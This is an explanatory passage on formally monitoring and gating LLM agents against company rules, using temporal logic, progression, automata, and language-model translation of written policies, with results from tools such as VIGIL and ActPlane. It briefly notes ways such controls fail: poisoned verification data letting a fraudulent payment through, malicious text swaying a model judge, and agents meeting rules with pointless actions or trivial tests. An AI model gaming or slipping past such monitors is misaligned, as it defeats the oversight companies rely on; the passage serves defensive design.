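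The experiments cannot show that enforcement misses real problems. In three simulations of 300 steps each, the agent gradually changed its mix of tools, its depth of delegation, or both its tools and its context, and the enforcement system raised no alarm. It could not have raised one, because the two forbidden tools were not among the six that the agent could use, and delegation reached a depth of at most five against a limit of ten. Fernandez says that the scenarios were designed that way. A later test used a standard agent framework, but with a scripted stand-in for the language model. The drift score did respond, passing its alarm threshold 206 steps after the change began in the simulation where the share of low-risk tools was set to fall from 75% to 15%.

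Some rules about the mix of tools an agent uses are easy to monitor but hard to enforce. For example, a rule might require at least half of the tool calls in a run to be read-only. A monitor can update the read-only share after every event. But an agent at 40% can still recover by reading more, so the rule is not a safety property. A gate that halts the run at 40% may stop one that would have met the rule by the end. Checking the share when the agent tries to finish is no better, because the agent could pass by making pointless reads.

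Memory also does not help with expectations nobody has written down. Fernandez calls the true distance from A₀ intractable to compute because A₀ is defined only implicitly. The record of the first 50 steps is a rough substitute, and using it assumes that early behaviour is correct.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tests temporal monitors on recorded attacks, warns that policies based on history can depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. For R3, an attacker who controls the directory used to verify bank details can get a fraudulent supplier into the verified set, and the gate will then approve the payment. The $2,000 limit is not vulnerable to this attack because it depends only on the amount in the request.

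## Writing ordering rules in temporal logic

R3, "pay no supplier before verifying that supplier's bank details in this run", concerns the order of events, so it has no total to cap. The standard formal language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each event. For example, pay(B) is true at an event where the agent pays supplier B. The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine propositions at one event, and temporal operators connect an event to later ones.

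| Operator | Holds at an event if | Rule for an agent | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, G φ | φ holds now and at every later event | Never delete a backup | G ¬delete |
| Eventually, F φ | φ holds now or at some later event | File a report | F report |
| Next, X φ | φ holds at the next event | Alert a person right after any failed payment | G(failed → X alert) |
| Until, φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every event before that | Do not ship until payment is confirmed | ¬ship U confirmed |

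The shipping rule comes from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, in which Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) monitor language model agents against rules of this kind. Another of their examples, that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice, is written G(invoice → F paid), with F nested inside G. Only "next" and "until" are basic operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

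### R3 looking forward and looking back

For supplier B, the obvious way to write R3 is:

¬pay(B) U verify(B)

This is too strict, because "until" requires the verification to happen at some point. A run that never deals with B would break the rule. The formula needs a second option, in which the agent never pays B at all:

(¬pay(B) U verify(B)) ∨ G ¬pay(B)

Logicians abbreviate this as ¬pay(B) W verify(B), where W stands for "weak until". This formula keeps the safety part of the stricter one and drops the liveness part.

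R3 can also look back from each payment. This requires an operator for the past, O φ ("once φ"), which holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier event:

G(pay(B) → O verify(B))

The same runs satisfy both versions, but the backward-looking one suits a gate better. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to answer yes or no immediately. O verify(B) always has a definite value at that point because it depends only on events already in the trace. The gate can store that value as a single bit, which becomes true when the agent verifies B and stays true. If the gate refuses the payment, the formula also shows what is missing. A gate can enforce the forward-looking version too, but it must track the status of the whole formula from the start of the run.

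### Matching the supplier and the date

Suppose the company writes R3 without naming suppliers, as G(pay → O verify). If the agent skips event 4 of the purchasing run, it pays B after verifying only A. The formula still holds, because the agent has verified somebody. Writing a separate formula for each supplier would solve this, but only if the company knew all the suppliers in advance. The general solution is a variable:

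G ∀s (pay(s) → O verify(s))

Here ∀s means "for every supplier s", and both mentions of s must refer to the same supplier. A rule may also need a time window. If a verification is valid for 30 days, and the trace covers more than one run, the formula becomes:

G ∀s (pay(s) → O[0, 30 days] verify(s))

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has both variables and time windows. In *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) gave a method for monitoring rules written in it. The method accepts operators that look into the past or a limited time into the future. The limit lets a monitor wait for the window to close before reporting a result.

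A rule about the future can often be rewritten to look back. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, use the example of a system that must notify a user within 30 days of processing data. They write it with the operator "since". The formula φ S ψ holds if ψ held at some point and φ has held at every event after that:

¬(¬notify S(>30 days) process)

In words, it must never be the case that the system processed data more than 30 days ago and has sent no notification since. R4 with a one-hour deadline has the same form, with o standing for an order:

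G ∀o ¬(¬close(o) S(>1 hour) place(o))

A monitor evaluates such a formula only when an event arrives. If the agent places an order and then does nothing, the monitor will not report the missed deadline until the next event. The harness can avoid this by adding a clock event to the trace every minute.

For the 30-day rule, a monitor needs to store only the time of the earliest processing not yet followed by a notification. Hublet and colleagues study when a company can change a rule without replaying the trace. The company can always shorten the deadline from 30 days to 15, because the stored time is enough to check the new deadline. Other changes can require a replay. For example, if the company added R3 halfway through a run, a monitor that had tracked only spending would have no record of which suppliers the agent had already verified.

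Monitoring takes more memory when rules contain variables. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* notes that rules without variables need only a fixed amount of memory. A monitor for R3, which has variables, must store a growing set of verified suppliers. Basin and colleagues proved that, under certain restrictions, their monitor's memory grows at most polynomially with the amount of data in the trace. In a related report, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues describe how the monitor discards information it no longer needs.

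### Verdicts before the run is over

Pnueli's LTL applies to infinite traces, on which every formula is either true or false. A monitor has only a prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

- satisfied, if every continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula
- violated, if no continuation does
- undecided, if some continuations do and others do not

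In one of their examples, which has the same form as R3, a C++ program must not start a thread (a parallel line of execution) before it has finished initialising. They write this rule as ¬spawn U init. It is permanently satisfied if initialisation finishes first and permanently violated if a thread starts first. Before either event, a monitor that can only answer "true" or "false" would mislead, because the program could still satisfy or violate the rule.

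Agent runs usually end, which changes what some formulas mean. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite traces, because processes such as business workflows take an unknown but finite number of steps. In this version, "eventually" means before the run ends, so G(place → F close) expresses R4 exactly as the company wrote it. "Next" splits into a strong operator, which requires another event to exist, and a weak one, which does not. The company's rule "alert a person right after any failed payment" could mean either, but if a run ends with a failed payment, the rule is broken under strong next and kept under weak next.

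A harness can also compute the verdict a run would get if it stopped now. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) describes a variant of LTL that replaces "undecided" with this provisional verdict, which later events can reverse. In the purchasing run, R4 is presumably violated from event 2, when the agent places the order, until event 7, when it confirms the order. The gate on the "finish" call described earlier lets the agent finish only while R4 is presumably satisfied.

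### Rewriting the rule after each event

One way to compute these verdicts is to rewrite the formula after every event, so that what remains is exactly what the rest of the run must satisfy. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza used this technique, known as progression, in automated planning. If φ′ stands for the result of rewriting φ, the rules are:

| Formula | After the event |
|---|---|
| A proposition | true if it holds at this event, otherwise false |
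| X φ | φ |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The rule for W is the same as for U, and "not", "and" and "or" carry over piece by piece. For R3 and supplier B, the formula ¬pay(B) W verify(B) can change in three ways:

- The agent verifies B: true ∨ (true ∧ the same formula), which simplifies to true.
- The agent pays B: false ∨ (false ∧ the same formula), which simplifies to false.
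- Neither happens: false ∨ (true ∧ the same formula), which simplifies to the same formula.

The table below shows progression applied to the whole purchasing run. In the last column, "place" means placing the order with supplier A, and "close" means confirming or cancelling it.

| Event | What remains of R3 for supplier B | What remains of R4 for A's order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬pay(B) W verify(B) | G(place → F close) |
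| 1. Verifies A | ¬pay(B) W verify(B) | G(place → F close) |
| 2. Places the order | ¬pay(B) W verify(B) | F close ∧ G(place → F close) |
| 3. Pays A | ¬pay(B) W verify(B) | F close ∧ G(place → F close) |
| 4. Verifies B | true | F close ∧ G(place → F close) |
| 5. Pays B | true | F close ∧ G(place → F close) |
| 6. Pays A | true | F close ∧ G(place → F close) |
| 7. Confirms the order | true | G(place → F close) |

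If the agent skips event 4, R3 still requires a verification when the agent pays B at event 5, so the formula becomes false. For R4, the extra part F close is added when the agent places the order and removed when the agent confirms it. If the run ends while F close is still in the formula, the agent has broken R4. The rest of the formula, G(place → F close), is satisfied at the end of the run because there are no more orders.

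Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for language model agents, although automata are more common in monitoring. With progression, each rule stays separate and readable, so the monitor can report which one the agent broke. A company can add or remove a rule during a run without rebuilding anything. The harness can also put the remaining formula into the model's prompt as a reminder.

Progression depends on simplifying the formula after each step. Amjad and colleagues note that unsimplified formulas can grow exponentially. Simplification keeps them manageable in most practical cases, but basic simplification can leave a formula undecided when its verdict is already settled. For example, if one department writes "never contact supplier C" and another writes "contact supplier C before the end", the combined rule is G ¬contact ∧ F contact, which no run can satisfy. But each event without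 contact leaves the formula unchanged, so a simple monitor reports "undecided" until the agent contacts C or the run ends. A full test for such contradictions exists but is slow. Alamdari and colleagues cite a view that these cases seldom arise in real specifications. They may be more common when different people write the rules, and a company can check for them before the run starts.

### The same monitor as an automaton

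The first formula for supplier B only ever becomes itself, true or false, so a program can monitor it with three states:

| Current state | Agent verifies B | Agent pays B | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

This is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Bauer and colleagues give a method for building one from any LTL formula. They build one automaton that tracks whether the formula can still turn out true and another that tracks whether it can still turn out false, then run the two together and merge states that behave alike. For the C++ rule, the combined automaton has four states, and merging reduces them to three. The result is the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula, and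 it reports each verdict at the earliest event that settles it.

In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. When Bauer and colleagues tried the method on a published collection of common software rules, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

### Adding the automaton to the agent's state

Adding the automaton's current state to the environment's state makes it possible to check an ordering rule from the combined state alone, as adding the remaining budget does for a spending cap. Suppose the state of the purchasing agent's environment lists open orders and unpaid invoices but not past verifications. At event 5, this state does not show whether the agent may pay B. The pair (s, q) does, where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. The agent may pay B from (B's invoice unpaid,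 satisfied) but not from (B's invoice unpaid, undecided).

The pairs form a new Markov decision process, known as the product of the automaton and the environment. Let δ(q, e) be the automaton's next state after event e. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′ as before, and the automaton follows along:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, e), and 0 otherwise

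Here e is the event that the action and its result produce. As with R1, a trainer can assign a cost of 1 to any step that enters the violated state and limit the average cost to zero. For R4, the trainer can assign the cost of 1 if the run ends while an order is open.

Each rule multiplies the number of states. With ten suppliers, there are 1,024 combinations of verified and unverified suppliers. Combining these with R1's 5,001 possible totals gives up to about 5.1 million times as many states as the original environment. Nobody lists all the states of a language model agent, so in practice the harness would keep track of the automaton's state. It could use that state to refuse payments, or include it in the text the model reads, for example as "B's bank details are not yet verified".

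The product can also reveal problems that a monitor misses, because a monitor for LTL treats every sequence of events as possible. In the earlier dead end, paying B makes it impossible to keep both R1 and R4. A monitor without the suppliers' prices would still classify both rules as achievable, since the agent might cancel A's order for free. A search through the product would find that no continuation keeps both rules, so a gate could refuse the payment to B. This works only if the company knows the suppliers' charges in advance.

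### Counting and adding up

LTL can count up to a fixed number. The rule "make at most three payments" forbids a fourth payment after a third, a second and a first:

¬F(pay ∧ X F(pay ∧ X F(pay ∧ X F pay)))

The automaton for a limit of three payments has five states, one for each count from zero to three and one for a violation. A limit of 50 payments needs 52 states and a formula nested 51 levels deep.

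LTL has no operator for adding up amounts. If all payments are in whole dollars, someone could define a separate proposition for each possible amount and build an automaton for R1 with 5,002 states, one for each total from $0 to $5,000 and one for a violation. The matching formula would be unusable, and changing the cap would mean rebuilding both. LTL cannot express some other rules about totals at all. "Never pay out more than customers have paid in" compares two totals whose difference can grow without limit, so no fixed number of states is enough.

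MFOTL can attach an amount to each payment, but in its original form it cannot add amounts either. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extended it with operators modelled on those of SQL, the standard language for database queries. In simplified notation, with i for a payment's number, s for the supplier and x for the amount, R1 becomes:

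G(SUM of x over all (i, s, x) such that O pay(i, s, x) ≤ 5,000)

The payment number matters because the formula collects distinct combinations of values. Without it, two payments of $900 to the same supplier would count as one. For R2, which caps distinct records, the same behaviour is useful. With r for a customer record, the rule is:

G(COUNT of r such that O sent(r) ≤ 50)

A cap on spending in any 24 hours takes more memory to check than a cap for the whole run, because the monitor has to store each payment for a day and then subtract it from the total. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that checks MFOTL rules by reading timestamped events one at a time.

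Arithmetic also makes early verdicts harder. Gianola and colleagues give the example of an agent that bookmarks the cheapest concert ticket on offer, replacing it whenever a cheaper one appears. Suppose a formula requires the agent to behave this way and to end up with a particular €100 ticket. Once the agent bookmarks a ticket for less than €100, no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula. A monitor that checks only past events would detect this at the end of the run. Detecting it immediately requires reasoning about every possible later price, and no algorithm can do this for all rules that involve even simple arithmetic. Gianola and colleagues identify types of rules for which it is possible, including some that combine arithmetic with data from a fixed database. A gate that checks R1, R2 or R3 on its own does not need to reason about later events.

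### Rules that no prefix settles

A monitor is useless for some rules because its verdict always stays undecided. Amjad and colleagues use one such rule, G(request → F answer), which requires every request to eventually receive an answer. No prefix can violate this rule, because it is a liveness property. If the agent never stops running, no prefix can satisfy it either, since another request may always arrive and go unanswered.

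Some rules with "eventually" don't have this problem. "File a report" is satisfied as soon as the agent files one, and "check the inbox at least n times" is satisfied at the nth check. But "check the inbox infinitely often" requires at least n checks for every n, and no prefix of a run can satisfy or violate it.

A rule can also become impossible to settle partway through a run. For example, a company might require that the agent either obtain approval at its second event or keep sending status updates forever. Approval at the second event satisfies the rule. If the second event is anything else, nothing that happens afterwards can settle the rule, so the monitor can stop.

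If the run ends, every formula is either true or false, but the result may not be what was intended. On a finite trace, "infinitely often" only requires the condition to hold at the last event, because no event comes after it. An agent could ignore its inbox all day, check it once as its final action, and satisfy the rule. A rule with a time window, such as "check the inbox at least once an hour", is closer to what the company probably meant.

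## Translating rules from natural language

Companies keep their rules in manuals, contracts and instruction files, and few of the people who write those documents know temporal logic. A language model can translate the rules into formulas, a process researchers call autoformalisation. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an August 2026 post by engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, describes one such tool. It translates written rules into Dogwood, a policy language that can refer to earlier events in the same session. A session is a series of requests that share an identifier, and a company can give each run its own identifier.

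### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the company's purchasing manual contains the sentence "Verify a supplier's bank details before paying it, keep spending to $5,000 per run, and use sound judgement when choosing suppliers."

AWS's tool first splits such text into rules that software could enforce separately, in this case R3, R1 and a rule about judgement. It then sets aside any rule that Dogwood can't express, which here is the rule about judgement. AWS puts this step before translation because a model that tries to translate an inexpressible rule can produce a policy that passes every later check but enforces something else.

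A language model then translates the remaining rules. It receives a list of the agent's tools, with the arguments that each tool accepts and the values that it returns. For R3, the model has to find the payment tool, the verification tool, the argument in each that names the supplier, and the returned value that shows whether the verification succeeded. The closest example from AWS is a bank that forbids a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account in the previous 15 minutes. In the notation used for R3, the translated rule is:

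G ∀a (transfer(a) → O[0, 15 min] verified(a))

Here verified(a) holds when an identity check on account a returns a positive result.

A compiler then checks that the policy follows Dogwood's grammar and that every tool and field it names exists. If the policy fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Finally, the tool returns each policy next to the sentence it came from, along with the rules it set aside, and a person reviews them.

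Dogwood refuses any call that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. A rule that grants something therefore becomes a permission with conditions, and a cap like R1 becomes a prohibition. If the company translated only R1, the agent could not pay anyone.

### Four choices in a spending cap

AWS advises rule authors to state four things that written rules often leave out: whether a rule counts attempts or completed actions, what period it covers, whose actions it adds together, and what happens exactly at the limit. R1, "spend at most $5,000 per run", shows why each matters.

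The word "spend" could refer to payments that the agent requests or to payments that go through. The two readings give different formulas:

Requested: G(SUM of x over all (i, s, x) such that O request(i, s, x) ≤ 5,000)
Completed: G(SUM of x over all (i, s, x) such that O paid(i, s, x) ≤ 5,000)

As before, i is the payment's number, s the supplier and x the amount. Suppose the payment service returns an error the first time the agent tries to pay supplier A, so the agent tries again:

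| Event | Total requested | Total completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests $1,800 for A and gets an error | $1,800 | $0 |
| Agent requests $1,800 for A again and the payment succeeds | $3,600 | $1,800 |
| Agent requests $1,900 for B and the payment succeeds | $5,500 | $3,700 |

This run breaks the rule on requested payments but not the rule on completed ones. When the tool translated a bank's $50,000 cap on transfers in 12 hours, it counted requests, which AWS calls the safer reading. The usage limits of Shivakumar and colleagues, described earlier, also count requests.

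AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that a payment waiting for approval has not been completed yet, so a policy that counts completed payments has to add the proposed payment to the total.

AWS's two pages also differ on payments that the gate refuses. The post counts refused calls as attempts, while the documentation records a refused request as an error, separately from authorised requests. If refused payments count toward the total, it stays at $5,400 after event 6, and the agent cannot pay anyone for the rest of the run. If they do not, the total stays at $3,700, and the agent can still spend $1,300.

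R1 states its period, which is one run. A company that wrote "$5,000 a day" would still have to choose between a calendar day and a sliding 24-hour period. With a calendar day, the agent could spend $5,000 just before midnight and the same amount just after. AWS's time windows slide, so a limit that resets at midnight needs a different control.

The rule is also ambiguous about whether the limit covers all suppliers together or each one separately. In the original run, the agent pays A $3,500 and B $1,900. This satisfies a $5,000 cap for each supplier but violates a $5,000 cap for the whole run, because the payments total $5,400.

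The fourth choice matters when the total lands exactly on the limit. "At most $5,000" allows a total of exactly $5,000, but "a $5,000 budget" may or may not. In an example in AWS's documentation, the policy refuses any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more, so an agent sending 1,000 at a time can make only two transfers. If R1 worked this way, an agent with $1,300 left could not spend all of it.

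This version of R1 settles these points: "The payments that the agent requests across all suppliers in one run must not total more than $5,000. A total of exactly $5,000 is allowed. Failed payments count towards the total, but payments that the gate refuses do not."

Other rules are ambiguous or incomplete. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C". For example, a shop might allow refunds "if the parcel is late or damaged and the customer has a receipt", which leaves it unclear whether a customer with a late parcel needs a receipt. The tool sometimes fills in a missing detail itself. A bank's rule against dispute descriptions that contain a Social Security number did not specify how confident the detector had to be, so the tool used the default threshold of 0.2.

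### Rules that do not translate

AWS lists four reasons why the tool may set a rule aside:

| Problem | AWS's example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is not about a particular action | Act in the customer's best financial interest | Put it in the agent's instructions, tests and training |
| The rule asks for a change, not a refusal | Remove a Social Security number from a note before storing it | Have other software edit the note, or refuse notes that contain one |
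| The language cannot express the condition | No wire transfers on weekends or bank holidays | Have the transfer tool check the calendar |
| The checker cannot see all the relevant events | At most ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions | Keep a shared count elsewhere |

Refusing actions also cannot enforce R4, which requires the agent to confirm or cancel every order. The restated version, "no finish while an order is open", could be translated if the agent had a "finish" tool. The company could also replace part of the rule about judgement with something more definite, such as "get three quotes before placing an order". A gate could enforce that, although the agent could still choose a bad supplier after getting three quotes.

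Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026, *ActPlane*) studied instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects to see how often written rules could be enforced. They divided the files into 2,116 statements and classified 1,361 as rules. Language models did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

| What a checker would have to judge | Share of rules | Example |
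|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use one kind of variable declaration instead of another |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

So for 83% of the rules, software could in principle observe whether an agent followed them. But only 26.4% of those rules, or about 22% of all the rules, specified every command and file that a checker would need. To enforce the rule about tests, for example, a checker has to know which command runs the full test suite in that project. Other rules depend on facts about the current task, such as whether the user has approved a change. Among the rules about several events, 95% needed one of these kinds of information. A company's compliance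 manual may be more specific than instructions for programmers, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues' system lets the agent fill in a rule's details after reading the project's files. For example, the agent might write a rule that blocks every commit until a particular test command has succeeded. The operating system then enforces the rule, even if the agent tries to commit from inside a script. The agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken rules that someone else loaded before it started. It could still choose a test that checks almost nothing, and Zheng and colleagues treat these rules as an aid for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. Language models can also write rules for people to load before the agent starts. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, safety rules written and loaded this way prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour seen without them.

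### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Suppose a model translates R3 for supplier B as:

G(pay(B) → F verify(B))

The formula is valid LTL, and some runs satisfy it while others break it. But it allows the agent to pay B before verifying B's bank details. No automatic check of the formula alone can find this mistake, because the mistake is that the formula differs from what its author meant. Researchers therefore measure these properties separately. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether a formula is well formed, whether any run can satisfy it, whether it is trivial, and whether it means the same as a reference formula.

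A model can write formulas that are grammatically correct but don't match the meaning of the original rule. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports results for small open-weight models, first alone and then with aids such as software that forces the output to follow LTL's grammar and a search for similar examples. The table shows the results with the aids that worked well for each model.

| Model | Well formed, alone | Well formed, with aids | Correct, alone | Correct, with aids |
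|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 92.8% | 7.1% | 38.5% |
| Phi3-mini-4B | 47.1% | 92.8% | 24.2% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4% | 92.8% | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nearly all | Nearly all | 68.5% | 78.6% |

With aids, Mistral-7B almost always wrote well-formed formulas, but most of them were wrong.

Larger models also make mistakes on difficult text. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems, without worked examples, and it translated only 49 correctly. One cause was the word "unless", which the model treated as a simple "if not" when it meant "until". The difference would matter for a rule such as "pay the monthly fee unless the contract ends". If each event is one month, these are the two readings:

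If not: G(¬end → pay)
Until: pay W end

Under the "if not" reading, the agent can skip the payment in the month the contract ends but has to pay again the next month, because the contract does not end in that month. Under the "until" reading, it has no further payments to make. GPT-4o is an older model, so current models may do better.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The check found missing temporal operators, misused operators, wrong logical assumptions and poorly defined propositions, any of which can occur in a well-formed formula.

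### Tests on rules for agents

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated a synthetic policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Researchers on an earlier project had written checks by hand for 23 of those rules. In the new pipeline, Gemini 3 Pro wrote policies in Cedar, an Amazon language that evaluates each request without keeping a history. A program checked the policies for errors and contradictions, and another language model compared them with the original text.

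Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, the hand-written checks had already prevented every violation of the 23 rules. The translated policies blocked 167 of these runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record.

Mondl and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of rules that their policies cover. But policies that wrongly blocked almost every change would give the same result, and they did not measure how many blocks were mistaken. Of the two policies that fired most often, 416 times each, one required the agent to restate the patient's details before changing a record, and the other required confirmation of the change. The results do not show whether the agents had skipped these steps or the policies had failed to detect them. Some of the other policies came from the earlier project's software, not from the written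 rules.

The translated policies were sometimes less strict than the hand-written checks. On ordinary tasks where the agent sent web requests directly, the hand-written checks found violations in 39.0% of runs, while the translated policies blocked 30.3%. This is partly because Cedar can refuse a tool call but not something the agent says.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms as well as missed violations. It checked agents against the written rules in skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. Claude Opus 4.6 translates each rule into one of a few standard forms, such as "A never happens" or "B must happen before A", or into a more general temporal formula. The translation can use only actions, arguments and values that appear in the recorded run. If part of a rule cannot be matched to the record, the system reports that part as unsupported.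 A logic solver then checks whether the run violated the formula.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 69 of the 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs. In one false alarm, the model left the word "bulk" out of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single event. When Li and colleagues removed the structured form that the model used for translation, VIGIL missed more violations, raised more false alarms, and more often turned rules about order into bans on a single action.

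These figures measure the whole system, including how well it recognises events, so they do not show what share of the rules the model translated correctly. VIGIL also translates the rules using the vocabulary of each run, so people have less opportunity to review the formulas in advance.

### Reviewing a translation

A reviewer may find it easier to judge what a policy does to real runs than to read its formula. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a newer AWS service, released as a preview. Before a team accepts a proposed policy, the service shows which recorded tool calls the policy would block. It also flags conflicts between rules. AWS lets companies run temporal policies in a mode that only logs their decisions, so staff can look for mistakes before the policies start blocking actions.

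Recorded runs reveal an error only if they contain a case where it matters. If every payment in the records succeeded, the two formulas for R1 give the same totals, so the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The company should add short test runs for each choice, such as a failed payment, payments to two suppliers, and a total of exactly $5,000. For each run, someone who knows what the rule means should write down the expected answer before seeing the policy's answer.

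A language model writes the translation from natural language into a formula, and it can misinterpret a rule. Once the formula is fixed, it gives the same answer whenever the recorded events are the same. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said that Greenlight's logic left "no chance of misinterpretation", according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. That is reasonable as a description of what happens after the translation, but wrong about the translation. In its guidance on Dogwood, AWS acknowledges that its automatic checks do not confirm that a policy means what the author intended, and leaves that judgement to the person responsible for the document.

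### The case for leaving rules in prose

A company could skip translation and have a language model read the written rules and judge each run. The model could work out which command runs the tests, or whether moving one meeting counts as a bulk change. A formula must specify these details in advance, and most of the rules that Zheng and colleagues studied leave them out. An error in a formula also recurs every time. Mondl and colleagues warn that if translated policies are too restrictive, developers may turn off the protection entirely.

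Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with a Claude Opus 4.6 judge that read the whole run. On runs from AgentDojo, VIGIL found 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge found 297 with 34. Most of these violations were visible in a single action. On the 152 runs from skills, where order and the identity of files mattered more, the judge missed 24 of the 72 violations and raised 5 false alarms, while VIGIL missed 3 and raised 8.

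R1 and R3 resemble the cases that the judge missed, since a checker has to add up payments or match each payment to an earlier verification. A formula does this reliably once the company has decided what to count. Errors also accumulate over long runs. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one, if the mistakes are independent. Malicious text in the run can also influence a language model used as a judge, but it cannot change a fixed formula.

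If R1 stays in prose, the model makes the four choices itself, and it may count failed payments in one run and ignore them in the next. With a formula, the company can make each choice once and test it. Writing a formula is worth the effort for spending caps and required checks, where a mistake can cost money and the events are easy to define. A rule such as "act in the customer's best interest" has to stay in prose, because a formula would cover only the parts that someone could spell out.

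## Recognising the events a rule refers to

R3 refers to two kinds of event, paying a supplier and verifying that supplier's bank details. To apply the rule, a monitor needs a component called a labeller, which detects at each step whether either event has just happened. Some labellers are short pieces of code that look up tool names, and others are language models that read every message.

Labelling a structured tool call is easy. A few lines of code can turn the agent's payment request into pay(B) and make verify(B) true only when the verification tool returns a positive result.

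Events are harder to recognise in free text. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent must warn customers about the cancellation fee before cancelling an order. The cancellation is a tool call, but the warning is part of an email. "Cancelling now will cost you $40" is clearly a warning, but "Our usual terms apply" might also be one if an earlier email explained the terms, so the labeller has to read more than the latest message. For this reason, Alamdari and colleagues define a labeller as a function of the whole history up to the current step.

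The company can avoid the difficulty by having the agent warn customers through a tool that sends a fixed text about the fee. The tool's name is then enough to label the warning. But every customer gets the same text, including those who needed a personal explanation. When software supplies all the labels, the verdict is also repeatable. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal rules to give runs a deterministic compliance score, with no language model as judge, and can use the same rules to gate an agent.

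### How labelling errors affect the verdict

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound, meaning that when it reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule. The theorem assumes a perfect labeller, which never reports an event that did not happen and never misses a relevant one that did.

Labelling errors accumulate over a run, as an agent's own mistakes do. If a labeller independently misses each event with a probability of 1%, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 events is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

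| Share of events missed | At least one miss in 10 events | In 100 events | In 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Misses are probably not independent, because a labeller that misreads a phrase once will tend to misread it in every email. The same 1% miss rate is also consistent with two extremes. If the labeller misses either all 100 events in a run or none, the chance of at least one miss is only 1%. If it misses exactly one event in every run, a different one each time, the chance is 100%.

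The effect of an error depends on the event and the rule:

| Labelling error | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Misses a payment to an unverified supplier | R3 appears to hold |
| Misses a verification | Later payments to that supplier appear to break R3 |
| Reports a verification that did not happen | Every later payment to that supplier passes |
| Misses a payment | The total for R1 is too low for the rest of the run |

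A single labelling error can affect every later verdict. If the labeller wrongly reports that the agent has verified B, the formula for B becomes true and no later event can change it. Alamdari and colleagues address this with a second version of their monitor, which keeps detecting violations by restoring the original rule after each verdict.

Because of the reset, the company has to write the rule carefully. With ¬pay(B) W verify(B), a genuine verification makes the formula true, the monitor resets to the original formula, and the next payment to B counts as a violation even though B has been verified. The company can instead write G(pay(B) → verified(B)), where the labeller keeps verified(B) true from the moment of verification. With this version, the monitor resets only after a violation, so it reports each unverified payment separately.

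### Judging whole logs and labelling single steps

Alamdari and colleagues used three simulated environments to test whether a language model is more reliable when it judges a whole log or when it only labels events for a monitor. The last column of the table gives the range of labelling accuracy across the six models for which they report it.

| Environment | Agent's task | Number of rules | Example of a rule | Labelling accuracy |
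|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks, a logistics puzzle | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
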